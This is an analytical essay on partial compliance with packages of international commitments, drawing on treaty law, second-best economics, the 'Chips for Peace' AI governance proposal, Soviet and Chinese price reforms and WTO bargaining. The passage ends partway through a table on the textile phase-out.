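# Partial compliance with international commitment packages, and the order in which their parts are carried out

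## Packages of commitments and the ways of complying in part

International agreements often join several commitments that negotiators mean to work together. An arms treaty may pair limits on weapons with inspections, and a trade treaty may pair tariff cuts with rules on subsidies and a procedure for disputes. Such a set of commitments is a package, and each commitment in it is an element. States, and companies that sign joint pledges, often carry out some elements but not others. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have studied the consequences. The question here is when partial compliance leaves the parties worse off than they would have been with full compliance, a planned introduction in steps, or no agreement.

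Suppose a state accepts three linked commitments on a polluting chemical: to halve its own output, to stop importing the chemical from countries outside the agreement, and to open its factories to inspectors. It carries out only the import ban, which its manufacturers welcome because it removes their foreign competitors. The state has then met a third of its commitments, but it has given its polluters a protected market, and its partners cannot see how much those factories produce. Proposals for AI can combine commitments in a similar way. "Chips for Peace", for instance, joins domestic safety rules, a sharing of AI's benefits and controls on the spread of dangerous systems.

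### Four ways to fall short

A package can be incomplete in who takes part, which elements the parties adopt, how far they carry out each one, and when they do it. Security and environmental treaties include examples of all four. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had more than 130 parties by the early 1990s, but India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside. Chayes and Chayes (1993) report in *On Compliance* that four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members were fully meeting the duty to report their consumption. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the two ships it converted were closer to 36,000. START, the treaty by which Washington and Moscow agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals, spread the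 cuts over seven years, in phases of three, two and two years.

Participation is partial when relevant states or companies stay out. A party that has joined complies partially if it carries out only some elements, or carries them out only to some degree, with no agreed plan for the rest. START was a gradual rollout, because the parties had agreed on dates for each step. Three years in, a government that had made only the first phase of cuts was in full compliance, though without the timetable the same number of missiles would have counted as a shortfall.

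A count taken on one day therefore cannot tell the two apart, and Chayes and Chayes warn that such a snapshot may mislead. They also excuse many delays that a treaty does not provide for, arguing that large social and economic changes take time regardless of its terms. That may be fair to the government concerned, but it leaves the other parties without a date after which they could call the delay a refusal, so this report counts an unscheduled delay as partial compliance. Human rights treaties are hard to classify because many governments ratified them expecting to comply over decades, while some, as Chayes and Chayes concede, never meant to comply at all.

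### Worse off than what, and for whom

The claim that partial compliance leaves people "worse off" is incomplete without an alternative for comparison and a specified group of people. The alternative may be full compliance, a gradual rollout or no agreement. The people may be those of the complying party, those of the other parties, or both groups together. These options give nine possible claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

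The claim that partial compliance is worse than full compliance is easy to support. The parties presumably negotiated the package because they expected it to be worth more than no agreement, and leaving out part of it will normally lose some of that value. The claim that partial compliance is worse than no agreement is stronger, because it requires an explanation of how an element does damage when others are missing. Suppose the full package is worth 10 to the parties together and no agreement is worth 0. If a half-performed package is worth 4, the parties should keep it, even though full compliance would be better. If it is worth −2, the elements in force are doing net harm, and the parties would gain by repealing them unless the rest are due to follow. A rollout that ends in the full package might be worth 7, because some benefits arrive late, but it is a fair comparison only if the parties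 could have agreed on a timetable and kept to it.

"No agreement" is also hard to define. It refers to what states would have done without the agreement, which may differ from what they were doing when they signed, since states change course for reasons of their own. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) face this problem because they define a treaty's depth as the distance between the conduct it demands and what states would have done without it. They suggest estimating the latter from conditions at signature or from the earlier trend, but acknowledge that both estimates are crude. START poses a further difficulty because the earlier trend was that of the Soviet Union, which dissolved after signing the treaty.

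### Free riding and leakage

The answer depends on the alternative and on the party, as a small example shows. Countries A and B emit the same pollutant. A cut costs the country that makes it 6, and the cleaner air is worth 4 to each country.

| What happens | A | B | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cut | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only A cuts | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Only A cuts, and half the emissions move to B | −4 | 2 | −2 |

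When only A cuts, B is free riding, because it benefits from A's cut without making its own. B does better than it would if both complied (4 against 2), and A does worse than with no agreement. Their combined payoff is lower than under full compliance but higher than with no agreement. A can foresee B's temptation to free ride and has the same temptation itself, so neither cuts unless something changes the payoffs. Game theorists call this structure a prisoners' dilemma.

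Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity from parties that restrict it to parties that do not. A free rider may go on as before, but with leakage B's emissions rise because A's fell, as factories close in A and open in B. In the last row A still pays the full 6, but B's emissions rise by half of A's cut, so the gain in air quality drops to 2 for each country. The two together do worse than with no agreement. With these numbers that happens once more than a quarter of A's cut leaks, though any profit B makes on the relocated business would raise the threshold.

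Free riding does not always stop cooperation. If a cut cost A only 3, A would make it whatever B did, because A's own benefit would be 4. Chayes and Chayes take this point from the economist Mancur Olson and use it to argue that the free-rider problem is overestimated. Fisheries provide evidence against their view. Downs and colleagues report that compliance in eleven international fisheries commissions was poor until states acquired exclusive 200-mile zones that they could police. Before then, governments had little reason to hold their own fishermen to rules that other countries were likely to break.

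### Lawful ways to accept part of a treaty

A state can take on only part of a package without breaking a promise. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules. Under Article 17, a state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits this or the other contracting states agree. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in *Article 17. Consent to be bound by part of a treaty*, call the article scarcely relevant in practice. States more often use reservations. A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or joining a treaty, in which it seeks to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. Article 19 allows a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

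Treaty drafters can also let states choose which parts to accept. An optional protocol is a separate treaty attached to a main one, which parties to the main treaty may join or not. Other treaties contain clauses that let a state opt out of certain provisions or opt in to extra ones. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), whose rules the UN's International Law Commission drew up, treats an opt-out made on joining as a reservation and places opt-ins outside the law of reservations. It also bars a state from adding a reservation after consenting to a treaty, unless the treaty allows late ones or no other party objects. A government that abandons an element halfway through therefore cannot easily use a reservation to make the omission lawful.

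Two rules in the Vienna Convention matter especially for packages. Article 20 requires every party to accept a reservation before it takes effect if a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented only because all would apply it in full. Under Article 21, a state that exempts itself from a provision also exempts its partners, to the same extent, in their dealings with it. This reciprocity gives partners some protection where obligations run between pairs of states, as tariffs do, but almost none where the obligation is to cut pollution, because nobody can withhold cleaner air from the reserving state alone. A party may also suspend a treaty, wholly or in part, after another party's material breach. None of these rules governs companies' pledges, because the Convention covers only treaties between states.

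A state can seriously damage a treaty regime by using an exception that the treaty allows. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned all commercial trade in ivory, but any member could opt out by entering a reservation. Chayes and Chayes argue that not much would have been left of the regime if Japan, a major importer, had done so. The United States and several European governments pressed for universal adherence, with hints of trade sanctions and a suggestion that Japan might lose its chance to host the next meeting. Japan did not enter a reservation. Hong Kong did, but let it lapse after six months. Five African producer states also entered reservations but agreed not to trade before the next conference.

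### What compliance rates show

Scholars have long disputed how common partial compliance is and how much it matters. Chayes and Chayes deny that anyone can measure the general level of compliance, and ask how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They still think it sensible to assume that states tend to comply, because following an existing rule saves officials from recalculating costs and benefits, governments rarely consent to treaties that run against their interests, and legal obligation itself influences what states do. Simmons noted in a 1998 review of the research that even some leading realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, would accept that compliance is fairly widespread.

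On this view, most failures to comply result from ambiguous wording, weak capacity or time lags rather than decisions to cheat. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, required early-warning radars to be "along the periphery" of the national territory, and lawyers could argue either way about whether Soviet stations up to 400 kilometres from the border complied. Most of the states that failed to report under the Montreal Protocol were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. The remedies are clearer dispute procedures, financial and technical help, and openness about what each party is doing, with sanctions kept for egregious cases.

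The two lawyers also think that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, much as police forces tolerate drivers a little above the speed limit. Their best example is a radar the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, in what was widely seen as a deliberate breach. The American government protested for years but never seriously considered withdrawing, because both sides were still keeping the basic bargain not to deploy missile defences. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Partial compliance was worse than full compliance, but the American government plainly judged it better than no treaty.

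Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. They compare the problem to a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears few wrong notes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the likelihood that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to sign. If they mainly sign those that require small departures from what they would have done anyway, compliance will be high with hardly any enforcement, and it will provide no evidence of how they would treat harder commitments.

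A model of tariffs makes the argument exact. Two states would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. With one, either can gain for a single period by cheating, after which the other withdraws cooperation for *n* periods. Let *T* be the one-period gain from cheating, *G* the benefit per period of keeping the treaty, and *δ* the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one. Cheating does not pay as long as

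*T* ≤ *G*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δⁿ*).

As the agreed cut grows, the temptation *T* rises faster than the reward *G*, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. With *δ* at 0.95 (an interest rate of 5 per cent), a treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 per cent needs two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the payoffs the model assumes.

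The historical evidence is more mixed. SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, and most of the early reductions in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments made retaliation under the new World Trade Organization close to automatic, whereas its predecessor had authorised sanctions only once. But START cut warheads by about 40 per cent with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that some agreements do require large changes with little enforcement, and that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

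Both camps cite the control of oil pollution from tankers as evidence. Limits on discharges at sea, in force from the 1950s, worked badly. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new ships, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes take this as evidence for the value of a rule that port officials can easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new regime introduced easy inspection and a heavy penalty together, so the case cannot show which of them raised compliance.

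Downs and colleagues have the better argument about what a high compliance rate proves. Their opponents themselves give the example of the whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. It is much less clear how often a lack of enforcement is the problem, since nobody has a reliable measure of an agreement's depth.

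The selection problem can also arise within a single package. A government that carries out four of five elements has a compliance rate of 80 per cent. If those four were easy and only the fifth required a real change in policy, the package may have had almost no effect.

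## When carrying out part of a package is worse than carrying out none

The argument that carrying out part of a package can do net harm has three premises. The first is that the elements interact, so the effect of each depends on which others are in force. The second is that one element does more harm than good on its own, and negotiators included another to cancel that harm. The third is that this other element is not carried out in time. In the example of the polluting chemical, the missing element is the limit on output, which would have kept manufacturers from exploiting their protected market.

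Carrying out part of a package is worse than carrying out none only if the elements interact, the side effects of the part in force outweigh its benefits, and the missing elements do not arrive in time. If the elements do not interact, a missing one makes no difference to those in force. If the side effects are smaller than the benefits, partial compliance is still better than nothing. Some delay can be acceptable, because a short loss may be worth bearing for a lasting gain. Suppose the first element of a two-element package causes a net loss of 2 a year on its own, but the full package brings a net gain of 4 a year. If the second element arrives two years late, the parties have lost 4, which they recover in the third year. If it never arrives, or the damage done while waiting is permanent, they may have done better not to carry out the first element.

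### What the theorem of the second best proves

A general result in economics, the theorem of the second best, supports the first premise. In a model of a perfectly competitive economy, an efficient outcome requires many conditions, such as the absence of tariffs and monopolies. If something prevents one of those conditions from holding, meeting the others does not necessarily improve the outcome, and the best attainable policy will generally depart from some of them as well. The theorem comes from Lipsey and Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956).

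*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarises one of their illustrations, which concerns tariffs. A small country makes good X and imports Y and Z at fixed world prices. Tariffs on the imports lead people to buy too much X and too little Y and Z, so the efficient policy is to abolish both tariffs. If the tariff on Z cannot be changed, the best policy for Y depends on how people use it. If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff on Y is between zero and the tariff on Z. If people use Y together with X, the tariff on Y should be higher than the tariff on Z. If they use Y together with Z, the government should subsidise Y.

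Lipsey also gives a formula for welfare in a country that spends equally on the three goods, so the example can be worked through with numbers. In this example, the country starts with a tariff of 33⅓ per cent on Y and 100 per cent on Z.

| Tariffs in force | Real income (free trade = 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 96.2 |
| Only the tariff on Z | 95.2 |
| Only the tariff on Y | 99.1 |
| Neither | 100 |

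Abolishing both tariffs is best, but abolishing only the tariff on Y leaves the country poorer than keeping both. People buy more Y and about a tenth less Z, which they were already buying too little of because of its tariff. But if both tariffs had started at 100 per cent, abolishing the one on Y would have raised income slightly, from 94.5 to 95.2.

The theorem therefore removes the presumption that carrying out part of a package is better than carrying out none, but it does not prove that doing so is worse, or even likely to be. It also gives no estimate of the size of any loss. The theorem does not apply where two parts of an economy do not affect each other. Lipsey accepts this exception but knows of few cases in which anyone has demonstrated it. International packages may contain more such cases, since negotiators sometimes join unrelated issues just to strike a bargain. Although the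 theorem is about an economy, it is conventionally used to judge institutions and policies, as *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* observes.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried in 1977 to restore a presumption in favour of doing whatever remains possible. A policymaker may know that an immovable tariff has shifted the best policy, but not in which direction. Departing from the textbook rule could then bring policy closer to the best one or take it further away. If each step away does more damage than the one before, a move in the wrong direction does more harm than a move in the right direction does good, so following the rule is better on average. For a package, the rule would be to carry out every element that is still available.

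Lipsey replies that damage need not grow in this way. In the tariff example, it levels off when tariffs are high, because no finite tariff can drive welfare to zero, and in that range departing from the rule is the better gamble. He later restated in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context. Ng's argument also assumes that policymakers don't know in which direction to depart from the rule. Parties to a package can often identify an element's side effect and the missing part that was supposed to prevent it. When they can, they have no reason to rely on averages.

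### Complementary elements and harmful elements

Writers on packages often treat "these elements support each other" and "one of these elements is dangerous alone" as the same claim. Some notation keeps them apart. Let *v*(*S*) be the value to a party of adopting the subset *S* of a package, measured against adopting nothing, so that *v*(none) = 0. Two elements A and B are complementary if each adds more when the other is in force, which means

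*v*(AB) > *v*(A) + *v*(B).

Element A is harmful alone if *v*(A) < 0. Neither condition implies the other, as three sets of invented numbers show.

| Case | *v*(A) | *v*(B) | *v*(AB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complementary, and neither harms alone | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Complementary, and A harms alone | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Not complementary, and A harms | −2 | 5 | 3 |

With the values 1, 1 and 5, most of the benefit comes from having both elements. A party that stops after one misses most of that benefit but is still better off than with no agreement. Complementarity by itself therefore supports only the weak claim that partial compliance is worse than full compliance.

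If A alone is worth −2, B alone 1 and both together 4, a party that adopts only A does worse than one that adopts neither. But the party can adopt B first, gain 1, and then add A to reach 4, without a loss at any point. If it failed to adopt B, it would not go on to A. The two tariffs follow the same pattern, since abolishing only the tariff on Y is worth about −1, abolishing only the tariff on Z about 3, and abolishing both about 4. If B alone also had a negative value, either order would begin with a loss, and the party would have to adopt both elements together to avoid it.

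Suppose A alone is worth −2, B alone 5 and both together 3. The full package is better than nothing, but A takes away 2 whether or not B is carried out, so the party would do best to keep B and drop A for good. It would be misleading to complain that partial compliance with A is harmful and that the rest must follow quickly, because carrying out B would offset the loss from A without removing it. A may be in the package because other parties want it. In that case the party is accepting a loss in exchange for something, and the argument about missing elements does not apply.

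### Chips for Peace, part by part

The three commitments in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) depend on one another by design. The paper suggests that the United States and its allies form a group open to most states willing to accept all three. Members would regulate the most capable AI systems in their own territory to a common safety standard, and would monitor the largest users of computing power to enforce it. They would share the benefits of safe AI, especially with states that would otherwise gain little. They would also keep dangerous systems from nonmembers through export controls on chips, limits on cloud computing and better protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

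According to O'Keefe, benefit-sharing compensates states for the burden of regulation and nonproliferation, and nonproliferation prevents nonmembers from undercutting regulation and undermining the sharing of benefits. The table treats the members as one party and considers each subset of the commitments. Its values are invented, and only their signs and order matter.

| Commitments in force | What fails | Value |
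| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety regulation | Developers can move to lax states, and outsiders can build what members forbid | 1 |
| Nonproliferation | Members' own developers follow no common safety rules | 1 |
| Benefit-sharing | Chips and models reach states that have promised nothing in return | −3 |
| Safety regulation and nonproliferation | Poorer states bear costs without compensation and have little reason to join | 4 |
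| Safety regulation and benefit-sharing | Outsiders can acquire powerful systems and undercut the members | −1 |
| Benefit-sharing and nonproliferation | Members spread systems that no common standard requires to be safe | −1 |
| All three | Nothing, if every member complies | 8 |

With these numbers, adding benefit-sharing to either regulation alone or nonproliferation alone lowers the value from 1 to −1, but adding it when both are in force raises the value from 4 to 8. Counting completed commitments would therefore be misleading, since a group that had carried out two of the three could be worse off than a group that had carried out one or none.

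Readers can reasonably dispute the signs. Regulation alone has a positive value here because O'Keefe allows that one state may be able to handle the risks within its own borders. That value would turn negative if enough development moved abroad. The −3 for benefit-sharing depends heavily on what members share. O'Keefe's list includes cash, subsidised access to models hosted by others, and help in building local capacity. A government can misspend cash, but it cannot use a hosted service to train a dangerous model. Chips and model weights are different because the recipient keeps them. The danger of the system also matters, and O'Keefe would exempt models that add little to large-scale risks from the scheme.

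O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a state accept computing power and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them, which would defeat the purpose of nonproliferation. The scheme's main penalty is expulsion, which cuts off access to advanced chips and software but does not recover what the state has already received. He concludes that sharing must give recipients real power and still withstand their defection. He treats the design of tools for this as an unsolved problem that may decide whether the scheme is viable.

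Leaving benefit-sharing until last avoids every loss in the table, with values of 1, 4 and 8. But O'Keefe wants benefit-sharing to win broad support for the whole package, and the likely recipients to help shape it from the start. Those recipients would have good reason to refuse a timetable in which they take on burdens now and receive benefits only later.

The package can also lose an element without anyone announcing it. O'Keefe notes that governments may regulate their leading national companies leniently for security reasons. Members would then have regulation on paper but only the other two commitments in practice. If China builds an independent chip industry and stays outside the group, export controls lose much of their effect even if every member complies. With the invented values, either failure could take the group from 8 to −1. Nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable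 cost, so members might not learn of a lapse in regulation until well after they had shared the benefits.

### Soviet partial price reform

No group of states has adopted Chips for Peace, so there are no results to compare with the table. National economic reforms can serve as a comparison instead, because governments introduce them in parts and economists have measured some of the results. However, a single government has more control over the parts than the members of a treaty do.

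In a planned economy the state decides what factories produce, who receives it and at what price. From 1988 the Soviet government relaxed its enforcement of the plan and let firms choose their customers, but it kept most official prices fixed far below what buyers would pay. In *The Transition to a Market Economy*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) model a reform of this kind, in which producers may sell to private firms at free prices but may charge state firms only the state price. In their model, producers divert subsidised materials from state firms to private ones even when the state firms value them more.

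An example with invented prices shows why. The official price of steel is 10 a ton. A state tractor factory can turn a ton into output worth 30, and a private workshop can turn it into output worth 15. Under an enforced plan, the factory gets the steel. If all prices are free, the factory still gets it, because it can bid more than 15. Under the partial reform, the factory is not allowed to pay more than 10, so the mill sells to the workshop, which offers 12. Each ton diverted this way reduces the value of output by 15. The loss occurs because the reform lets the mill choose its buyer without letting the factory raise its bid.

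In *Reversing the Soviet Economic Collapse*, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) apply this reasoning to Soviet data. The damage spread because a typical Soviet factory had one supplier and could not buy elsewhere. When a delivery failed, the factory cut production while its other materials deteriorated, and on building sites some supplies rusted while workers waited for the rest. The value of contracted deliveries that firms failed to make rose from about 2 billion roubles in 1988 to 17.7 billion in 1990, and reached 10 billion in the first quarter of 1991 alone. New construction capacity fell from 95 per cent of construction spending in 1987 to 86 per cent in 1990. Total output fell by 2 per cent in 1990, and in the first quarter of 1991 it was 8 per cent lower than a year earlier.

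These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The share of enterprises that broke their contracts rose from 17 per cent in 1988 to 25 per cent in late 1990, but it had been 23 per cent in 1987. Higher wholesale prices inflated the 1991 figure for missed deliveries. A firm may also fail to deliver because its own supplier failed, so the data do not distinguish diversion from its consequences. Shleifer and Vishny write that the decline also came from workers spending their time searching for scarce goods and from firms hoarding materials because they distrusted the currency. Both happened because the government held prices down while letting money incomes grow, by 17 per cent in 1990. They claim only that the breakdown of coordination explains part of the collapse, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

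### China's dual track

Murphy and colleagues also offered their model as a description of China's earlier reforms, but its prediction fit poorly there. China's economy grew by about 9 per cent a year in the 1980s and 1990s. In *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, Lin, Cai and Li point out that China became the most successful of the economies moving away from central planning, although some economists had regarded piecemeal reform as self-defeating.

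Lau, Qian and Roland (2000), in *Reform without Losers*, attribute this result to the way China combined plan and market. Under this "dual track" system, a producer had to deliver a fixed quantity at the plan price and could then sell anything beyond it at the market price. In the steel example, the mill must supply the tractor factory's quota before it sells to the workshop, so the workshop's bid of 12 can attract extra steel but cannot reduce the factory's supply. Those who had benefited from low plan prices kept that benefit, and everyone could also trade beyond the plan.

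Figures in Qian's *How Reform Worked in China* (2002) fit this account. State purchases of home-grown grain hardly changed between 1978 and 1988, from 47.8 to 50.5 million tons, while total production rose from 305 to 394 million. Planned deliveries of coal grew from 329 to 427 million tons between 1981 and 1989, but market sales more than doubled, from 293 to 628 million. The plan's share of steel fell from 52 to 30 per cent, although the planned tonnage stayed fairly steady. Qian describes the logic as an instance of the theory of the second best, which holds that removing one distortion may do harm while another remains.

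The dual track was also a partial reform, since it kept official prices for the planned quantities, but it had a safeguard that the Soviet reform lacked. The Soviet experience suggests that freedom to sell, on its own, was worse than no reform. Standard economic advice was to add free prices for all buyers. The Chinese government instead added enforced quotas, using a planning bureaucracy it already had. A party that cannot obtain the missing element of a package may therefore be able to find a substitute that blocks the same side effect. In *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, Lau, Qian and Roland make success conditional on a feasible original plan and on the state's continued enforcement of it.

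The Chinese state's enforcement of its quotas is open to question. Li (2003), in *Measuring Corruption under China's Dual-Track System*, compared what state-owned manufacturers sold into the plan with what users received from it. He estimates that officials diverted about a third of all planned industrial output between 1987 and 1989 and earned profits equal to roughly 10 per cent of national income. They bought goods at plan prices and passed them through chains of trading companies, which had few assets beyond their official connections and each added a small approved margin. The price of one shipment of steel plate rose from 1,750 to 4,600 yuan a ton after 129 transactions on paper. Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, objects that the phrase "reform without losers" leaves out the class of people who grew rich on the gap between the two prices. These people also had an obvious interest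 in keeping the gap open.

If a third of planned output was diverted, it is puzzling that Chinese industry did not break down as Soviet industry did. One reason may be that a Chinese factory that did not receive its planned steel could buy it at the market price. The factory lost money to corrupt officials but kept producing. Soviet state firms often lacked the cash or the legal right to match a higher bid. If so, the quotas protected output well in grain but less well in industry, where the open market kept much of production going. The claim that nobody lost is too strong. The two countries also differed in monetary policy and political stability, so comparing them cannot show how much the quotas contributed.

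Expectations also limit how far the Chinese lesson applies elsewhere. *Dual Track Liberalization* shows that people who foresee such a reform can change when they trade, for instance by holding goods back until they can sell them freely, and that this may undo the reform's benefits. An anticipated reform keeps its advantages only if the old policy fixed quantities as well as prices, as planned economies did. States usually know a treaty is coming because they negotiate it for years, so its safeguards may have to cover the period before it takes effect.

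### Whether the argument justifies inaction

A government that dislikes an agreement can use this reasoning as an excuse to do nothing, claiming that no element is safe until every other government has carried out every other element. Some economists object to the second-best theorem on related grounds. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses it as fit for the blackboard but unable to advance the analysis of public issues, which call for plausible reasoning rather than proof.

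Lipsey largely shares that view of how policy advice works, but he does not conclude that the theorem is useless. He thinks advisers must combine theory, evidence and judgement to look for improvements that suit the particular case. He gives the example of a developing country that follows standard advice and abolishes its sugar subsidies. Subsidised American sugar then destroys the local industry, and its workers stay unemployed. Abolishing the subsidies in this country alone does harm, even though freer trade in sugar may be a good aim. Lipsey does not think this justifies massive tariffs, because he regards departures from a competitive market as undesirable unless there are good reasons for them.

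A refusal to act also needs a justification, because the theorem does not imply that either meeting one more condition or leaving it unmet must help. A government that refuses to adopt an element should be able to name the side effect it fears, the missing element that would prevent it, and why neither a different order nor a safeguard such as a quota would do. If it cannot, it probably objects to the burden of the element itself. The case for caution is stronger when the step would be hard to reverse.

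After the Soviet collapse, Shleifer and Vishny called for rapid liberalisation of prices, which the earlier reform had left out. They did not recommend a return to the plan, because they thought nobody could enforce it any longer. They also wanted governments to stop printing money, because free prices without monetary restraint risked hyperinflation. But they advised freeing prices even if that restraint never came. This would be another partial reform, and they had helped to model the dangers of partial reform, but they thought open inflation would do less damage than the shortages the country already had under fixed prices.

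## Unequal costs and bargains that join separate issues

A government may accept an element that harms it because other parties offer something in return. The elements of such a package need not interact. Each one divides its gains and losses unevenly, as in this bargain between parties A and B over two unrelated issues.

| Issues carried out | A | B | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
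| Only issue 1 | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Only issue 2 | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Both | +3 | +3 | +6 |

B would refuse an agreement on issue 1 alone, and A would refuse one on issue 2 alone, but both would sign a package of the two. Suppose they sign and then carry out only the commitments on issue 1. B ends up at −2, worse off than with no agreement, although the two parties together gain 3. A gets 5, more than it would get from full compliance, so it has no reason of its own to go on to issue 2. Anyone who judged the package by the combined payoff would miss B's loss.

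Money could replace issue 2. Both parties would gain from issue 1 alone if A paid B more than 2 and less than 5. But governments rarely pay each other for such concessions, as Conconi (2018) notes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, so A has to compensate B with a concession on another issue.

### Linkage as exchange and as pressure

Political scientists call joining separate issues in one bargain "issue linkage". Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that the well-known attempts of their day were mostly efforts by a state that dominated one area to extend its power into others, and had little to do with mutual benefit. They used the economic theory of exchange to argue that linkage can also help states reach agreements that benefit all of them. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous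 strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, state in general form that a linked agreement can be profitable to every country even when each separate agreement is profitable only to some.

Adding issues can also prevent a bargain. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) shows that an extra issue may create or enlarge the range of deals that all parties would accept, shrink or eliminate that range, or help the stronger party to take more. Suppose A insists on adding a third issue that is worth 1 to A and −4 to B. The full package is then worth 4 to A and −1 to B, so B rejects a bargain it would have signed without the third issue.

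Linkage can also help to enforce an agreement after the parties sign it, because a party can answer a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. As in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, a party complies if its gain from cheating is no larger than the benefits it would lose during the punishment, discounted by *δ* a year. If the payoffs in the table recur every year, the full package is worth 3 a year to B, and B saves 2 by dropping issue 1 while A still delivers issue 2. If A responds by suspending the package for one year, B will comply if 2 ≤ 3*δ*, so B must value next year's benefits at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

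This works only if A can take back what it has given. A can restore a tariff within weeks, but it cannot recover technology that B has already learned to use. The threat may also add less than it seems to. Conconi reports a result by the economists Bernheim and Whinston, first derived for firms that collude in several markets. If the parties are alike, and the issues are independent and alike, linkage adds nothing to enforcement, because a party that cheats on everything gains more as well as losing more. She also describes work by Limão in which linking trade to an independent environmental issue shifts enforcement power from trade to the environment, making the environmental promise more secure and the trade promise less so.

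Governments may also refuse to link issues. Carraro and Marchiori model countries that first vote on whether to link an environmental agreement, whose benefits reach everyone, to a technology agreement, whose benefits go mostly to its members. Linkage can increase the number of countries that cut pollution but reduce the number that cooperate on technology. The vote must be unanimous, and each country supports linkage only if its worst outcome with linkage is better than its best outcome without it. This rule assumes that countries are very cautious, and less cautious ones would accept linkage more often.

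### From the Tokyo Round codes to the single undertaking

Governments have tried both separate and linked agreements in world trade. Before the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995, they negotiated under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in long sessions known as rounds. The Tokyo Round of 1973–79 produced a set of codes on subjects other than tariffs, and each government could choose which codes to sign. Developing countries generally stayed out of them, according to *The Millennium Round and Developing Countries*. Governments could refuse rules that would hurt them, but they could not trade concessions in one code for concessions in another.

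The next negotiation, the Uruguay Round of 1986–93, ended with the opposite rule, the single undertaking, which required a government that wanted to join the WTO to accept nearly all the agreements together. Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, counts 17 trade agreements in the annexes, and members could make no reservations to them. He reports several accounts of the rule's origin. Some say that its drafters put it in the round's opening declaration to overcome opposition from Brazil and India, which wanted to keep services out of the GATT talks. Others say that American negotiators turned to it in 1990 to avoid the fragmentation and free riding that had followed the Tokyo Round.

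The rule made it hard, at least on paper, to adopt only part of the package. Wolfe notes that in practice, special treatment for developing countries makes members' obligations differ considerably, and national implementation is very uneven.

### New rules in exchange for markets

The central bargain of the Uruguay Round resembled the one in the two-issue table. Developing countries accepted rules on services, such as finance and telecommunications, and on intellectual property, such as patents. Industrial countries had the advantage in both fields, and in return they promised to open their markets for textiles, clothing and farm products. *The Millennium Round and Developing Countries* describes the intellectual property agreement as harmful to developing countries by itself, but necessary to gain concessions elsewhere, above all on textiles. Nordås (2004), in *The Global Textile and Clothing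 Industry*, likewise gives the prospect of freer textile trade as one reason these countries stopped resisting the new subjects.

To fit this case, the table's payoffs have to be the values that governments place on each issue, which may differ from the effects on their populations. Trade negotiators treat lower import barriers as a sacrifice because domestic producers lose sales. *The Unbalanced Uruguay Round Outcome* argues that the rich countries' cuts in barriers benefited rich and poor countries alike, but that the new domestic regulations could be costly to the poor countries that adopted them. So the industrial countries' "−2" reflected mainly political losses, while the developing countries' "−2" also reflected economic losses.

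### The textile phase-out

Industrial countries had limited textile imports since the 1950s. From 1974 the Multi Fibre Arrangement extended the limits from cotton to wool and synthetic fibres. By 1981 the United States had quota agreements with 20 exporting countries and territories and consultation arrangements with another 11, which together covered 80 per cent of its textile and clothing imports. The Uruguay Round's Agreement on Textiles and Clothing replaced this system with a ten-year transition to ordinary trade rules. At each stage, an importing country had to bring a minimum share of textile and clothing products, measured by its 1990 trade volume, under those rules.

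| Start of | Share freed (per cent) | Running total | What importing countries did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 16 | 16 | Canada freed work gloves, the only product under quota that any of them freed |
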